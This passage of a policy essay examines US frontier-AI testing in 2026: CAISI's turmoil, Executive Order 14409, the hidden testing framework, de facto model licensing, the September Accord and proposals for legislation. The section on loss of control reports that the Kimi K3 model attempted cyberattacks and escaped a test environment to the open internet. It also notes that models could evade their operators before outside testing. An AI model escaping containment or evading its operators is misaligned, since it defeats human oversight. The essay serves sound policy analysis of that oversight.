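CAISI also leads TRAINS, a task force set up in November 2024 to test AI for national security risks. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. They concentrate on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The article opposes compulsory testing, which it says could slow American developers and help large companies hold back open-source rivals. It favors leaving test design to the market. That could work for coding or accuracy, which customers care about and can check, but no private tester can lawfully access nuclear or intelligence secrets without the government's help.

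The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI the "right institutional home" for this work. Companies may like CAISI partly because it cannot compel them to do anything.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job in April after four days, according to a letter to Commerce from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The center still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

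The White House has meanwhile taken a larger role in running CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarizes a story in The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI in the spring. A White House official said that poor coordination with Commerce had made the move necessary. CAISI is therefore still a civilian body, though not a very independent one.

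### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump's June 2 order, printed in the Federal Register, gave other agencies the lead in testing frontier models. Most of the oversight of models is in section 3. Section 2 covers cyber defense, including the clearinghouse for software flaws, and in section 4 Trump told prosecutors to prioritize hacking and fraud committed with AI.

| Clause | What Trump ordered | What he left open |
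|---|---|---|
| 3, opening | Treasury, the NSA and CISA set up the process within 60 days, consulting Commerce and the White House | Who settles disagreements among them |
| 3(a) | Classified benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities"; the NSA director designates "covered frontier models" | Where the threshold lies |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask whether a model qualifies | What happens if they don't ask |
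| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before "trusted partners" get the model | What happens if officials find a danger or need longer |
| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together | Who qualifies, and when everyone else gets the model |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorizes compulsory licensing | Whether officials may use other laws to the same effect |
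| 5(c) | Nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court | How a developer could appeal |

The NSA director has to consult two White House officials, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department before designating a model. The director does not have to consult the Commerce Department, which has the most experienced model testers. The NSA director also works for Defense Secretary Hegseth, who has blacklisted one of the leading developers.

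The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no date for a public release. Just Security points out that officials and a developer could in theory limit a model to those partners forever. Trump cited no statute for the process, and Just Security expects that courts would have quickly blocked a compulsory permit that had no statutory basis.

A month may be too short for officials and a developer to agree on how serious a flaw is and how to fix it. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) considers what happens if they still disagree when the month ends. Formally, the developer can go ahead, but it would have to consider what the government did to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

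### Secret tests and a secret framework

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. Gizmodo notes that the story relied on unnamed sources, but Budd (2026), a Republican senator, took it seriously enough to write to Cairncross and Kratsios. He asked them to let CAISI publish where possible, since outside researchers and companies use its results.

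Despite the halt, CAISI and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. But Khanna complained in August that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject it was assigned to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

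The administration finished the framework for section 3 in August but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether companies can share their models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office nevertheless refused to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

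Some of the framework, such as the exact benchmark questions, should probably stay secret, but that doesn't justify hiding how long a review takes or who makes the decision.

### Does the United States now license AI models?

Officials had begun to influence releases before the June order. In the spring, the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to about 70 organizations beyond the 50 that already had it. On June 12, the Commerce Department's export controls took two newer Anthropic models off the market.

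Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that the big question after June 12 was whether the government was singling out Anthropic. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that it was not. Sam Altman called the government's request for a limited release "bad news", because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

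Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both conclude that the country now licenses models in practice. The first organization is progressive and the second leans right, so this is not just a partisan complaint. (Adam Conner wrote both the progressive group's article and *The Many Open Questions*, so those two count as one opinion.)

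They are mostly right. No law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, and OpenAI could have refused the request. But after June 12, a leading developer would have been reckless to ignore such a request. The pressure came before the framework existed, so it had little to do with the NSA's new role. It came from the threat that a civilian department would use its power over exports.

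But the arrangement lacks most of what makes licensing useful. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine without approval, but it knows what evidence regulators want and can challenge a refusal in court. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, not even the administration knew in June what a developer had to do to satisfy it. Without a written standard, the arrangement gives developers no specific safety requirements to meet.

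Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical scenario in which officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but under the present rules outsiders would probably not find out.

### The September Accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that breaking it carries no legal penalty, though it leaves room for later laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a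 start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

Five days later Trump announced Jay Clayton's AI task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian regulator, as its joint head. According to Deccan Chronicle, the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

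Its officials have since met the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan reports January dates for control standards and board reviews, in addition to the December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Nobody has yet said what the auditors must test or whether the public will see their findings.

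### Secure buildings or open courtrooms

The NSA's knowledge of how foreign hackers work helps it judge whether a model would make them more dangerous. It has secure buildings and experienced staff, and it has avoided the deep cuts made at CISA. If its testers find that a model can break into a common operating system, they can keep the details from people who would exploit them. A small civilian office would need years to build the same expertise and capacity for secret work.

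CAISI can already test in classified facilities, so the military's buildings matter less than the NSA's staff, who are harder to replace. But military bodies are no better protected from politics than civilian ones. The Brennan Center describes the removal of the NSA's leaders in 2025 as a political purge.

A civilian agency can publish its results, so hospitals and smaller developers also learn about dangers. It normally has to publish draft rules and answer comments, while federal law exempts military functions from this requirement. Companies can sue either kind of agency, as Anthropic has shown, but a judge can review a published standard more effectively than a classified score. A civilian agency can also consider fraud and harm to children, which are not part of the NSA's job.

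In 2026, though, civilian agencies mostly lacked these advantages in practice. CAISI largely stopped publishing when the White House told it to stop. Commerce used export controls, which are exempt from public comment, and a White House office refused to release the framework. Moving the tests from the NSA to CAISI would change little if the same few officials still decided what anyone could learn.

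### Nobody has the job of testing for loss of control

Section 3 covers only hacking ability, which is relevant to loss of control because a model that can't hack would have trouble escaping from a well-secured computer. Hacking benchmarks measure this ability, but loss of control also depends on what a model does without being asked. TRAINS adds biological and chemical weapons, and NNSA tests for nuclear ones. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, so they could include loss-of-control tests, but no order or statute requires such tests.

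Kimi K3 is an example of what such a system can miss. In their July assessment, CAISI and the British institute found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna writes that in August it escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Outsiders were testing its performance at the time, so a failure of great interest to safety researchers came to light partly by luck.

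The government's tests can also come too late for this purpose. A developer may use a new model on its own computers for months before anyone outside gets access, and the model could evade its operators during that time. Developers may consult the NSA about a model still under development, but they don't have to. Testing a version without safeguards shows the most a model can do, but a loss-of-control test also needs the version the company uses, with the permissions it has in normal use.

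Britain's AI Security Institute studies loss of control. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was over, so one of the few government teams working on the problem may get less time with new models. The Accord's auditors could do some of the work if the January standards called for it. A safety group with a good test should therefore send it to the six companies and the task force now.

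### Mixed designs

The Atomic Energy Act was a compromise in which civilians made decisions and the military could object. Trump's order roughly reverses this, since the NSA director decides and others advise. Congress could restore the earlier arrangement by having CAISI designate models and letting the NSA appeal to the president. The NSA would still run the hacking tests, and an official who wanted to overrule CAISI would have to do it in writing.

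Budd requested a more modest version, in which the NSA and CAISI work together and CAISI publishes what it safely can. This would need no new law, but it would last only as long as the White House supported it.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing program before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control, among other dangers. The Energy Department seems ideal for this role because it is a civilian body with weapons laboratories, but its secretary also runs the Genesis Mission and would be promoting AI while judging its safety. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over much the same conflict.

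The Center for American Progress would let a president temporarily restrict a model if officials had to disclose their actions and courts could review them. Congress might also be able to overrule the officials. The center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this approach. Such limits would have constrained Lutnick's order in June. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors would add a check on the NSA's benchmarks.

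Transformer doubts that even a budget like that of the much larger British institute would give CAISI the authority it needs, because CAISI's duties are not set out in law.

The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license models. Such an authority would best separate the testers from agencies that use or promote AI, but it would take the longest to set up, and agency independence is less secure than it used to be. In June 2025, Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had created so that reactor safety regulators would have no other mission.
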